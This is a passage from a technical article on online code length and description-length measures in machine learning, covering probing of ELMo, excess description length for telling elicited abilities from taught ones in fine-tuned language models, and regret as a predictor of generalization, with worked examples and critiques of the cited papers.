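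Grünwald and Langford concede that their proof covers only classifiers that output a bare class, while practitioners mostly apply this kind of conversion to classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks. For decision trees, practitioners usually allow a different error rate in each leaf, which avoids the problem but makes the model larger. A neural network's confidence can likewise vary between inputs, so the proof's construction doesn't carry over directly. Grünwald and Langford leave open whether similar failures exist for networks, but they suspect so because such models are still usually misspecified.

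A different selection rule fixes the problem. It adds a penalty to the training error rate and picks the classifier with the smallest value of

$$\frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c)) + \ln m}{2m}}.$$

If classifier 0 has prior probability 0.1, it scores 0.22 in the example and the lucky classifier scores 0.46. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule converges to the best error rate for any prior that gives every classifier some probability.

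Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, worked out exactly how bad the ordinary two-part rule can get. In the worst case, its error rate tends to

$$1 - 2^{-H(\mu)},$$

which is 39% when the best classifier's is 20%, and 18% when the best is 5%. The result is always better than guessing, but for small μ it can be many times the best error rate.

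They also multiplied the bits that name the classifier by a weight λ. The ordinary rule has λ = 1, and any fixed λ can lead to a suboptimal classifier. A weight that grows with the number of labels m, such as the square root of m, removes the problem, but one that grows as fast as m can make the rule ignore the data. With 10,000 labels, the square-root weight is 100, so the lucky classifier's name counts as 600,000 bits and the rule rejects it. Bob could still decode a message with such long names, but Alice would send far more bits than necessary, so guaranteeing the best accuracy in the worst case means giving up the shortest code.

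Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in a more ordinary setting. They fitted polynomials to data whose true relationship was a flat line. Half the points lay exactly on the line and the rest were scattered around it, but the model assumed equal noise everywhere. With 100 points, Bayesian averaging over polynomials up to degree 50 overfitted. As they added data, the posterior moved towards ever more complex models.

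Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, about 0.4 in this case. For a single chosen model, this is equivalent to a weight λ of 2.5. They attribute the failure to a conflict between scores, in which the average over models predicts better in log loss than any single model does, and this harms its squared error. They consider standard Bayesian inference fine for someone who wants a low log loss. In one of their settings, cross-validation worked when they scored it by squared error but not by log loss. They say that whether such failures occur in real data needs further study.

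### A limit on the number of mistakes

One link between code length and accuracy holds for any data and any learner. Suppose a model ranks the wrong class first. That class has at least as much probability as the true one, and the two add up to at most 1, so the true label has probability 1/2 or less. It therefore takes at least 1 bit. Labels that the model gets right take at least 0 bits. Adding up over the dataset gives

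$$\text{online mistakes} \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i) \;=\; \text{online code length in bits}.$$

The uniform code for the first block takes at least 1 bit per label, so the limit also holds there, regardless of what Bob would have guessed.

The limit is most useful when the code is short. Bornschein and colleagues obtained an MNIST code of about 3,000 bits, which implies at most about 3,000 mistakes on 60,000 labels, or 5%. Their CIFAR-10 code of 31.9 kilobits allows mistakes on up to 64% of the labels, which is too weak a limit to be of much use. In the confidence example, the 286-bit model made 50 mistakes.

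For two classes and a calibrated model, the limit on the expected number of mistakes is half as large. If the model gives its preferred class probability 0.7, it is wrong 30% of the time and the label takes 0.88 bits on average. At any confidence level, the average code length in bits is at least twice the error rate, and it is exactly twice only at probabilities of 1/2 and 1. The 286-bit code therefore implies at most 143 expected mistakes.

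High accuracy puts no upper limit on code length. The model that gave every true label probability 0.51 made no mistakes but needed 971 bits, and giving a single true label probability 0 makes the code infinitely long, even if the model predicts every other label correctly.

The limit applies to the running average of mistakes made by models trained on part of the data. If more data makes the learner better, its final error rate should be lower than this average, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it. Grünwald and Langford use the same inequality to show how badly the Bayesian classifier can do. The Bayesian code is at most a few bits longer than the code that uses the best classifier alone, which takes about m·H(μ) bits. The share of labels that the Bayesian predictions get wrong is therefore at most H(μ) plus an amount that vanishes as m grows. If the best classifier has an error rate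 of 5%, H(μ) is 29%.

### Real and random tags

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* reports the best-known experiment in which accuracy and code length disagree. Voita and Titov trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict parts of speech from ELMo's representations. Researchers use probes to find out which properties a network's representations encode.

A probe with high accuracy might have learned the property from the representations or memorised which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to tell the two apart. Each distinct word gets one tag, drawn at random with the frequencies of the real tags, and keeps it wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words.

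Voita and Titov used both sets of tags on the same 950,000 words, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context, and layers 1 and 2 also use the rest of the sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
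| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 75% longer. The variational code was also longer for the random tags, at 267 kilobits compared with 163 for the real ones.

Many English words, such as "run", can be a noun or a verb, and a representation without context doesn't show which, so accuracy on real tags is limited at layer 0. Accuracy on the random tags has no such limit, because the word alone determines the tag, and a large probe can memorise most of the word-tag pairs. But the probe has to learn those pairs one word at a time, while real tags follow patterns that apply across words, so the learning curve for real tags drops much sooner.

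The probe sizes after pruning with the variational code support this explanation. At layer 0, the inputs to the probe's last two layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes, each with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the probes. It was higher for the real tags only with the smallest probes, which had 50 units per layer and were too small to memorise the random tags. The online code was shorter for the real tags with all ten probes. Its length ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits for the random tags, compared with 163 to 173 for the real ones, so the probe's size affected how many bits memorising took.

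The random seed also changed which layer had the higher accuracy. With one of five seeds, the probe on layer 1 had an accuracy of 97.48% and the probe on layer 2 had 97.31%. With another, the figures were 97.38% and 97.48%. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is only 57 words in the test set. The code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart under all five seeds. This shows that code length is the steadier measure, but not that its ranking is correct, because nobody knows the true order of the two layers.

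### Trained and untrained networks

Probes on untrained networks also reach surprisingly high accuracy. To see whether code length separates trained from untrained networks more clearly, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and ran probes for seven tasks. The table shows results for layer 1 of the trained and untrained networks, with accuracy converted to error rates. The last column gives the online code length for layer 0, which has no information about context.

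| What the probe predicts | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Code, trained (kilobits) | Code, untrained (kilobits) | Code, layer 0 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.2% | 4.3% | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 13.6% | 22.4% | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Grammatical relation | 6.0% | 9.7% | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Type of named entity | 5.0% | 6.5% | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Semantic role | 8.1% | 15.6% | 212 | 365 | 381 |
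| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 7.1% | 9.3% | 51 | 65 | 60 |
| Relation between two nouns | 24.8% | 30.9% | 8.8 | 11.8 | 15.9 |

Voita and Titov conclude that code length shows large differences that accuracy hides. The difference between accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7% does look small, but it means the error rate nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%. Across the seven tasks, using the untrained network raised the error rate by 25% to 95% and the code length by 27% to 90%, so both measures show an effect in the same direction and of roughly the same size.

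The code lengths still show where the saving comes from. For parts of speech, going from layer 0 to the trained layer 1 saves 270 kilobits. The untrained network already saves 168 of them, so mixing in the neighbouring words helps a lot even when the weights are random. For phrase types, the untrained network saves only 68 of 579 kilobits, and training accounts for the other 511.

Comparing layers 1 and 2 of the trained network is harder. For named entities and relations between nouns, the online code was slightly shorter at layer 2, while the variational code was shorter at layer 1. When code lengths differ by only a few percent, which one is shorter may therefore depend on the choice of code.

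### Information or ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned what a comparison between representations can show. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a representation and the labels. A network computes its representation R from a sentence S, and processing can't add information about a task T. In symbols,

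$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S),$$

a result known as the data-processing inequality. If someone could reconstruct the sentence from the representation, the two sides are equal. Under mild conditions, then, BERT's representations (BERT is another language model) hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the usual preference for simple probes. The best-performing probe, however complex, gives the tightest estimate of the information.

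If this is right, most differences in code length between contextual layers must reflect how easily a particular probe can extract information, not how much information the layers contain. The layer 0 results also fit this reading. The random tags depend only on the word, so layer 0 determines them almost completely, but it determines the real tags only partly. This explains why accuracy was higher for the random tags. The code was still shorter for the real tags because they were easier to learn.

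Voita and Titov see this as a strength of the method. They argue that a good representation also makes the rule for predicting the labels simple, and they intend their code length to include the effort of finding that rule.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, later moved towards the same view. They pointed out that the earlier argument assumes a probe that knows the true distribution, which no probe trained on limited data does. With unlimited data and computing power, they write, there would be no point in using pretrained representations. They replaced mutual information with Bayesian mutual information, which depends on the learner and on the number of labels it has seen. It is the learner's average log loss without the input minus its average log loss with the input.

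Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips, and a learner with no data starts out expecting them to match with probability 2/3. Predicting X takes 1 bit on average without Y and 1.085 bits with it, so seeing Y adds 0.085 bits to the learner's average code length. Learner B did worse than the uniform code after 100 labels for a similar reason. Processing the input can also raise Bayesian mutual information, so a representation can be more useful to the learner than the text it came from.

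In experiments on parts of speech and grammatical relations, high-dimensional representations such as BERT's did harm when labels were very scarce, because the learner overfitted and predicted worse than it would have from the class frequencies alone. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, a relative of BERT, did best.

Pimentel and Cotterell plot Bayesian mutual information against the number of labels. The area under that curve is the number of bits that a Bayesian code is expected to save by using the representation. As the number of labels grows, the Bayesian mutual information for a learner whose model class contains the truth approaches the true mutual information, and ease of extraction stops mattering. A ranking by code length therefore depends on the probe and the number of labels. It can show that parts of speech are easier to learn from layer 1 of ELMo than from layer 2, but not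 that layer 1 holds more information about them.

### Probing in 2025 and 2026

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested methods that highlight the words in a text that most influenced a model's answer. They gave five language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Useful highlights should reveal whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. To test this, they trained a probe to predict the source of the answer from the scores of the five most highlighted words, and reported the online code length in bits per case as one of several measures.

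They also computed the mutual information between the scores and the source, as a share of the label entropy. They added the code length because mutual information has no penalty for complexity and overfits easily. The two measures showed similar trends, which isn't surprising, since a probe with only five numbers as input has little to memorise. When a single passage contradicted the model's memory, masking words one at a time and measuring the effect on the answer removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source in a typical case. MechLight, their own method based on the model's attention heads, removed about 17%. Two widely used methods, integrated gradients and attention weights, removed only about 9%. With two passages to choose between, MechLight did best and removed about 25%.

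*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. The probe makes a single pass with replay of earlier examples, and a control task checks for memorisation. Under the paper's strict standard, the probe should shorten the code for the real property, while the code for the control labels should be about as long as the uniform code or longer.

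The ELMo probes would fail this test, because they compressed the random tags by factors of about 7 to 17. They could do this because each word kept its random tag throughout the text, so a probe that memorised the tag could reuse it when the word appeared again. If every occurrence had its own random tag, as with shuffled labels, no probe could reliably beat the class-frequency code. A control code shorter than the baseline is therefore a warning sign only when the control labels have no pattern that a probe could memorise and reuse.

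## Measuring how much the model learned from the labels

With learner A, Alice sent 1,600 labels in 1,320 bits, 1,880 fewer than the uniform code takes. That saving reflects everything that helped the learner predict, including what it knew before it trained on any labels, so it doesn't measure how much the learner learned from the labels. One can rise while the other falls. For example, a pretrained model that predicts well from the start saves many bits but has little left to learn from the labels.

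### Bits saved and bits absorbed

The savings are the uniform code length minus the online code length. Excess description length (EDL) measures what the model learned. It is the online code length minus the number of bits Alice would need to send the same number of new labels if Bob already had the trained model. For example, if learner A has a test loss of 0.40 bits per label after training on all 1,600 labels, then 1,600 new labels of the same kind would take 640 bits. Alice's online code took 1,320 bits, so the EDL is 680 bits. Donoway and colleagues interpret these bits as predictive information that the model's weights absorbed during training.

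Learner B took 1,670 bits. If it also finishes at a test loss of 0.40, its EDL is 1,030 bits. Learner C starts from a pretrained network. Its losses on the five blocks are 0.8, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.42 bits per label, and it also finishes at a test loss of 0.40.

| Learner | Online code, bits | Savings, bits | EDL, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,320 | 1,880 | 680 |
| B, slower | 1,670 | 1,530 | 1,030 |
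| C, pretrained | 751 | 2,449 | 111 |

The savings and the EDL add up to 2,560 bits in every row, because the online code length cancels:

$$(n\log_2 K - L^{\text{online}}) + (L^{\text{online}} - n L_{\text{test}}) = n(\log_2 K - L_{\text{test}}).$$

So among learners with the same final test loss, each extra bit of savings means one bit less of EDL. Donoway and colleagues prove a per-label version of this identity, with the starting model's loss in place of log2 K. Learner A's loss fell by 1.6 bits per label, from 2.0 to 0.40, of which 1.175 bits are savings and 0.425 are EDL. The EDL per label is the average loss over the online run minus the final loss, so it is only part of the improvement.

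B's higher EDL doesn't mean that B learned more, since B used more bits than A and ended up no better. In an extreme case, a learner could give every class probability 1/4 throughout the first epoch, and only then train on all the labels and reach the same final loss. It would save no bits, and its EDL would be 2,560 bits, the largest in the example, although its final weights could be as good as A's. EDL counts the bits used in learning, including those an inefficient optimiser wastes. Donoway and colleagues ask whether some training algorithm could maximise EDL "and thus learning efficiency", but among learners that reach the same test loss, the most efficient has the lowest EDL. They make the same point elsewhere in the paper, noting that a lower EDL at a given test performance means that fewer examples were enough.

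### Three losses to subtract

Regret, surplus description length (SDL) and EDL all subtract a floor from the online code length, but they use different losses to set it. Suppose learner A has a training loss of 0.30 bits, and the best setting of its weights would have a loss of 0.35 bits on new examples.

| Measure | Loss that sets the floor | Bits per label | Floor, bits | Result, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
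| Regret | Final model on the training labels | 0.30 | 480 | 840 |
| SDL | Best the model class can reach | 0.35 | 560 | 760 |
| EDL | Final model on test labels | 0.40 | 640 | 680 |

Regret needs only the training data, while EDL also needs a test set. SDL, which Donoway and colleagues take from Whitney and colleagues (2021), needs a number that nobody knows for a deep network. In practice, one can replace that number with a chosen target loss, and SDL then counts the bits needed to bring the learner to that target.

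Savings and compression factors depend on the size of the dataset, and subtracting a floor deals with this problem. Suppose that learner A stops improving after 1,600 labels and Alice goes on to send 10,000 in total. The code grows to 4,680 bits, the savings rise from 1,880 to 15,320 bits, and the compression factor rises from 2.42 to 4.27, though A has learned nothing more. Its EDL is still 680 bits. Dataset size can even reverse a ranking, as in the catch-up phenomenon.

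The floor solves the problem completely only if the learner stops improving. If its loss after t labels is the best possible loss plus c/√t, the SDL after n labels is about 2c√n and keeps growing, while the EDL is about c√n, half as much however large n becomes. For a classical model with d independent parameters, the excess loss is about d/(2t) nats, so SDL grows like (d/2) ln n and EDL stays d/2 nats below it. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL converges to SDL with unlimited data, but only when both are divided by n. For any learner that approaches the best loss, both quotients go to zero, so the theorem doesn't show that SDL and EDL themselves become close.

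Donoway and colleagues argue for EDL mainly because it can be computed for a dataset of any size. Computing SDL for a target loss requires the learner's loss to fall below the target well before the data run out, which often doesn't happen with small fine-tuning datasets.

Computing EDL multiplies the test loss by n, so any error in that loss is multiplied too. Suppose the loss per test label has a standard deviation of 1 bit. With 400 test labels, the mean is uncertain by 0.05 bits, which adds an uncertainty of 80 bits to learner A's EDL of 680 bits. With a million training labels and 10,000 test labels, the uncertainty is 10,000 bits, possibly more than the EDL itself. The test set should therefore grow with the training set.

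Coarse blocks also distort EDL more than they distort the code length. If the loss follows the c/√t learning curve and the best possible loss is zero, a schedule with growth factor r multiplies EDL by √r. Doubling blocks therefore inflate EDL by 41%, compared with 21% for the code length. With 40 blocks and a growth factor of 1.15, EDL is inflated by about 7%.

### When EDL is zero or negative

For shuffled data, the online code length is on average a sum of test losses, so the expected EDL is

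$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_{i-1}) - L(\theta^*)\big],$$

where L is the loss on new examples, θ_{i−1} are the weights before training on label i, and θ* are the final weights. The sum can't be negative if the final model predicts at least as well as the earlier models did on average. Donoway and colleagues prove non-negativity under a stricter condition, that no training step raises the expected loss on new examples. They say that stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate on smooth losses meets it, as does training that stops before it overfits. Learning rates large enough to cause oscillation can break it, and so can long training on a small dataset.

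Overconfidence alone can make EDL negative. If learner A trains for too long and its test loss rises from 0.40 to 0.90 bits while its accuracy stays the same, the floor becomes 1,440 bits and the EDL becomes −120 bits. Refitting the temperature may bring the EDL back above zero. Anyone reporting EDL should therefore say when training stopped and whether the final model was recalibrated.

Random labels are a natural control, because no learner can compress them on average. A learner that keeps giving every class probability 1/K has an online loss and a test loss of log2 K, so its EDL is zero. This result doesn't hold for every learner, although Donoway and colleagues state it for random labels in general. Suppose a network memorises 1,600 random labels in four classes and then, on each new input, gives one class probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its test loss is 4.99 bits per label.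 If the online code took 2.1 bits per label, the EDL would be about −4,600 bits.

The EDL on random labels can also be positive. A pretrained model may start out confidently wrong, need 3 bits per label for the first 200 labels, and then settle on probabilities of 1/4, which gives an EDL of about 200 bits. It has learned to be less confident, which helps on new examples but has nothing to do with the task. A control run on random labels measures this effect for a given model.

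### One decisive example

Donoway and colleagues use small artificial cases to explain how EDL behaves. One is meant to show how a single example can greatly improve a model. A learner considers m rules equally likely, and only one of them agrees with the first label it sees, so its uncertainty about the rule drops from log2 m bits to zero. They conclude that a single two-class label can provide many bits of information.

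Their formal version doesn't show this. It assumes that exactly one rule fits the observed label and that equally many rules predict each of the k possible labels. So m must equal k, and the label takes log2 m bits to send and removes the same amount of uncertainty. In general, a label can't on average provide more information about the rule than its own entropy, which is at most 1 bit for two classes.

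A surprising label can provide more than that. If only one of eight equally likely rules predicts "spam" for a certain email, and the label is "spam", it takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the correct rule. But seven times out of eight the label is "not spam", which takes 0.19 bits and leaves seven possible rules. The label provides 0.54 bits on average.

The case does show how useful a few bits can be later. In an example from Donoway and colleagues, the question "What is 2 + 2?" has three correct answers: "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". If a language model finds these three readings of the task equally likely, the first example takes 1.58 bits and shows which one the user wants. If the model can do the sums, the next 1,000 answers then take almost no bits instead of up to 1,580, but the EDL is still only 1.58 bits.

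### Many facts to collect

In another of these cases, the learner must collect many unrelated facts. Suppose that a classifier has to assign 1,000 plant species to 16 families, and that nothing about a species reveals its family. A label takes 4 bits when its species is new to the learner and nothing after that. If K is the number of facts and Δ the number of bits each one saves, the expected EDL after n labels is approximately

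$$K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

| Labels | Species seen | Online code, bits | Test loss, bits | EDL, bits | EDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 381 | 3.62 | 19 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 2,528 | 1.47 | 1,057 | 1.06 |
| 1,790 | 833 | 3,332 | 0.67 | 2,137 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.00 | 3,998 | 0.40 |

After 100 labels, the learner has received 381 bits but can use almost none of them, because most new examples involve species it hasn't seen. Those bits become more useful as it sees more species, and the EDL levels off at 4,000 bits, or 4 bits for each of the 1,000 species. Donoway and colleagues associate the peak in EDL per label with nearly complete coverage, but by their formula the peak comes at 1.79 labels per fact, when the learner has seen 83% of the species. Seeing all of them takes about 7,500 labels on average.

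Rare facts have less effect on the test loss than common ones. Learning a rule that saves 1 bit per label but applies to only 5% of inputs lowers the test loss by 0.05 bits. A training set made up mostly of those rare inputs can take many bits to send and still improve the test loss only slightly.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

When fine-tuning improves a language model's score, it may have taught the model something new or only brought out something the model could already do. Donoway and colleagues call these teaching and eliciting. The difference matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because someone with very little data may be able to bring out an ability the model already has.

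A model scores poorly before training whether an ability is hidden or missing, so Donoway and colleagues look instead at how the EDL per label changes with the size of the dataset. The table shows this for learners A and C. The test loss is the loss on the next block, except in the last row, where it is 0.40.

| Labels trained on | A: EDL per label, bits | C: EDL per label, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
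| 200 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 800 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1,600 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

C's figures fall from the start, as Donoway and colleagues expect when training elicits an existing ability. A's figures rise and then fall, as in the plant example, which they treat as a sign of teaching. The figures rise when the test loss drops faster than the average of all the losses so far, which happens when a learner makes slow progress for a while and then improves quickly.

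Donoway and colleagues report these patterns in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a smaller model, TinyStories-1B, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When they shuffled the labels at random, the EDL fell to nearly zero. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, extends the method to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

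In the most convincing experiment, the researchers taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, before fine-tuning it on the target task. The EDL per label then followed the eliciting pattern instead of the teaching one, and the information the model needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the researchers controlled what the model already knew, the change in pattern can't be explained by one task being easier than another.

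A learning rate that is too low, or that the schedule raises gradually from zero, can also cause an early plateau, and could make EDL per label rise in a model that already has the ability. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the training algorithm fixed in any comparison. Checking that the pattern holds at a few different learning rates would be safer still.

A low EDL isn't enough to show elicitation either. A model that learns nothing from the labels has an EDL near zero, and so does one that was good at the task from the start. A large fall in test loss with a small EDL is the sign of a hidden ability. Learner C, for example, cut its loss from 0.8 to 0.4 bits with an EDL of 111.

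### Bits per trainable parameter

The EDL also gives a way to estimate how small an adapter can be. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Donoway and colleagues divide the EDL by the number of trainable parameters. In eliciting tasks, adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once this ratio exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, while in teaching tasks the limit was above 1 bit per parameter.

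By these figures, an eliciting task with an EDL of 1,000 bits needs between 10,000 and 100,000 trainable parameters. A teaching task with an EDL of 100,000 bits needs about 100,000 parameters or fewer. The two tasks could need adapters of similar size, even though the teaching task involves 100 times as much information. Donoway and colleagues have no theory of why the limits lie where they do.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits.

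*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) compares pretrained and untrained networks more directly. A small pretrained language model, bert-tiny, adapted to a sentiment task by adjusting about 1,800 to 2,600 numbers, a count equal to 0.43% to 0.62% of its trainable weights. Small networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%. The paper warns against extending the result to large language models because it comes from one small model and one task.

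The limit for teaching is close to estimates of how much a weight can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even with weights rounded to 8 bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, measured a couple of bits per trainable parameter in LoRA adapters, and this depended less on the adapter's size than they had expected. Their measure includes memorised details of the training data, while EDL counts only what helps on new examples, so EDL should reach its limit sooner.

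Some researchers reject the division into eliciting and teaching. *From Style to Facts* calls the similar contrast between customising a model for a task and giving it new facts "a distinction without a difference". Its experiments with Gemini 1.5 models suggest that how well a model learns depends instead on specific properties of the training data. The models generalised much better from facts in question-and-answer form than from the same kind of material in articles, and numbers could be harder to retain than categories.

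The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The pre-teaching experiment shows that prior knowledge changes how much information a model needs, but it doesn't show that every task falls clearly on one side. If a model already knows half of the facts a task requires, its EDL would lie somewhere in the middle, and reporting that number is more informative than choosing a category. The number also calls for caution, because the same fact may give different EDLs when it is presented in an article and in a question.

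### Regret and the generalization gap

Since regret needs no test set, Yang and colleagues asked whether it can predict how well a network generalizes. The generalization gap is the difference between performance on test data and on training data, measured either in loss or in error rate. Regret and EDL differ by exactly this gap, added up over the dataset:

$$\text{regret} = \text{EDL} + n\,(L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{train}}).$$

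For learner A, that is 840 = 680 + 1,600 × 0.10.

Yang and colleagues trained 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, varying the depth, batch size, dropout rate, random seed and strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They computed each regret from 40 blocks and compared it with the generalization gap. On CIFAR-10 they also compared it with six quantities based on mutual information, which Kawaguchi and colleagues had estimated for the same grid of settings. The table includes three of these six quantities. It gives the Pearson correlation, which measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation, which considers only the ranking.

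| Quantity | Pearson, loss gap | Pearson, error gap | Spearman, loss gap | Spearman, error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the inputs in the network's layers, averaged | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Information about the training set in the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Both kinds combined, smallest over the layers | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

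Regret did best in every column. The most similar measure is the information in the weights, which is also meant to capture how complex the trained model is. Yang and colleagues attribute its weak results to the estimation method, which approximates the distribution of all the weights by a Gaussian. On CIFAR-100, the correlations were also above 0.9, but there was nothing to compare them with, because the estimates of mutual information didn't finish within 48 hours.

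The high correlation with the loss gap is partly expected, because the gap is one of the two terms that make up regret. When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, its training loss is close to zero, so regret nearly equals the online code length and the gap nearly equals the test loss. The online code length is a sum of test losses for networks trained on less data. So the experiment largely shows that networks which predict well after training on part of the data also predict well after training on all of it.

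The result is still useful to someone who has no test set, but the last block alone would serve the same purpose. On CIFAR-100, that block holds more than 6,000 images, and the loss on them directly estimates the test loss. The six quantities compared do not include this estimate, so the comparison does not show whether the other 39 blocks add anything.

### Do the weights' bits hide in the online code?

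Yang and colleagues also want to explain why regret should predict generalization. Blier and Ollivier had argued informally that the online code must contain a description of the trained network, because Bob ends up with the network as well as the labels. But every bit of the message encodes a label, and it isn't obvious how many of those bits also describe the weights.

Yang and colleagues answer this with a particular code for the weights. Imagine keeping the inputs, drawing the labels again from their true distribution, and repeating the training. The weights vary from one repetition to the next, and T(θ|X) is the probability of ending up with the weights θ. A code based on this distribution describes θ in −log2 T(θ|X) bits. If training involves random choices that Alice and Bob haven't fixed beforehand, she can recover the bits spent on those choices by the bits-back argument. The average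 length that remains is the mutual information between weights and labels, given the inputs. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\ge\; I(\theta;Y\mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{\text{online}})\big],$$

where P is the true distribution of the labels given the inputs and Q_online is the one that the online code uses. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the average regret is at least as long as the description of the weights.

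The theorem depends on a condition:

$$Q_\theta(Y \mid X) \;\ge\; T(Y \mid X, \theta).$$

The left side is the probability that the final model gives to all the training labels, which is 2^−480 for learner A. The right side is the probability that the true labels were the ones used in training, given only the inputs and the final weights. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the network fits its training labels nearly perfectly and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. They expect it to fail when the network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that its weights reveal the labels. They can't check the condition directly, because nobody can compute T for a deep network.

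The theorem depends entirely on the condition, because for a single dataset the two are equivalent. By Bayes' rule, T(θ|X,Y)/T(θ|X) equals T(Y|X,θ)/P(Y|X), and substituting this into the single-dataset version of the theorem gives the condition itself.

The condition may not often hold exactly. A network stores millions of weights to many digits, and changing one training label shifts at least some of those digits. The exact weights therefore probably identify the labels almost uniquely, which brings the right side of the condition close to 1. Any network with a training loss above zero would then fail the condition. The practical effect is small for networks that fit their training labels well. Since no probability exceeds 1, the same lower bound holds for the full online code length without any condition. The full code length differs from regret only by the hindsight code length, which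 is small for these networks, so in that sense Blier and Ollivier's claim still holds.

The theorem may not measure what the model learned from the labels. The mutual information between weights and labels, given the inputs, can't exceed H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains in the labels once the inputs are known. If every photograph determined its label, drawing the labels again would change nothing. Training with a fixed seed would then produce the same weights each time, and describing them would take zero bits, however much the network had learned about cats. The quantity in the theorem therefore measures how much label noise the weights retain. The rule that the network learned appears in the other term, the divergence between the true distribution and the online predictions, which is the extra code length caused by the learner's poor predictions early in training.

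Three CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, so the final model encoded the training labels in more bits than the online code had used. All three were small, with very strong weight decay and training accuracy below 25%. Yang and colleagues attribute these outliers to underfitting, which breaks the condition. A negative number can't be an upper limit on any description length, so regret can't measure the complexity of such networks.

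### A guarantee that excludes nothing

Yang and colleagues turn the theorem into a limit on the test error, using earlier results that connect short descriptions with good generalization. Their setting has m training examples and n test examples, divided at random. For stochastic training, the limit applies to the combined error rate e on training and test examples together. When the training error is zero, it reads

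$$-\log_2(1 - e) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\left[\log_2\binom{m+n}{m} + \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]}{\delta} + \log_2\frac{2\xi}{\delta}\right],$$

where δ is the allowed chance that the limit fails and ξ is a constant that depends on m and n. The binomial term is there because the prior over weights depends on which examples are in the training set. The argument needs a prior fixed before the division, so the description must also name the division.

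That term alone makes the limit useless. If m and n are equal, naming the division takes nearly 2 bits per training example. Even with zero regret, the inequality then allows 1 − e to fall to nearly 2 to the power −2, a combined error of nearly 0.75. But the training half contains no errors, so the combined error can't exceed 0.5 even if every test label is wrong. The same problem occurs with 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples, where the inequality allows a combined error of about 42% and the largest possible is 17%. In general, the binomial coefficient is at least ((m + n)/m) to the power m, so the inequality always permits an error on every test example.

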